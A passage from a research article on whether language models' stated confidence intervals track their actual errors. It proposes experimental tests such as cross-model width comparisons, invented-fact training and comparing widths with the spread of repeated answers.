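and then correlates the two differences. A positive correlation means that the model with the wider interval tends to be the one with the larger error. If both models see that a question is hard and widen their intervals, that shared judgment doesn't create a correlation, provided that difficulty raises both models' errors by about the same factor. The comparison also gives no credit to a model that is simply the better judge of difficulty, because its widths would predict the other model's errors just as well as its own.

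The expected correlation is small because the difference between two models' log errors includes the chance variation in both errors. Suppose the part of each model's log error scale that the other doesn't share has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the chance variation in their errors is independent. Even if both models knew their own uncertainty perfectly, the correlation would be only 0.26. With 1,000 questions, a researcher could detect a correlation half that size. Qin and Andriushchenko's data would be suitable, because their 11 models all answered the same 1,000 questions.

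### Questions that look equally hard

Another test is to hold visible difficulty constant. A researcher could ask people or other models to rate how hard each question looks, group questions with similar ratings, and correlate width with error within each group. Seo and colleagues' test with unfamiliar subjects comes close to this for right-or-wrong answers. They found that some predictable difference between questions remained even after they controlled for type and subject, so matching questions by hand is unlikely to remove every cue.

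Invented facts offer better control. A researcher could make up the populations of 400 towns, teach a model a random 200 of them, and then ask it for an interval for each of the 400. No outside reader could tell from the questions which towns the model had learned. If the model's intervals were narrower for those 200, it would have to be using something about its own state. Park and colleagues used part of this idea when they tested yes-or-no self-assessments with fictional facts, but they didn't test intervals.

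### Width and repeated answers

A researcher can also compare a model's stated widths with the spread of its repeated answers. She would ask each question perhaps 20 times for a point estimate alone, then ask for an interval in a separate conversation, so that the request for an interval can't influence the estimates. No published study appears to have done this for stated intervals. Within groups of questions that look equally hard, the results would suggest different explanations:

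| Do answers vary more where errors are larger? | Are intervals wider where answers vary more? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model reports a useful signal about its own uncertainty |
| Yes | No | The model has a useful signal but leaves it out of its intervals |
| No | Yes | The intervals reflect the model's inconsistency, which is a poor guide to its errors |
| No | No | The intervals follow a default or some other cue |

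A near-zero correlation between width and error would support the original conclusion most strongly in the last row, though the model could still have some other signal. In the second row, the conclusion would be wrong, or would at least apply only to what the model reports.

The information needed to state the spread seems to be available before a model writes its answer. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* trained probes on Llama-2-7B's internal activity from before it had produced any digits, and the probes predicted how much its answers would vary. They worked less well on unfamiliar data. Their 90% intervals contained 82% of the model's answers on types of real-world data absent from their training, and 68% when they were trained only on artificial data.

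Spread is not a perfect standard either, because a model can be consistently wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of the Amazon share price were much closer to each other than to the true price. An interval that matched their spread would have been far too narrow.
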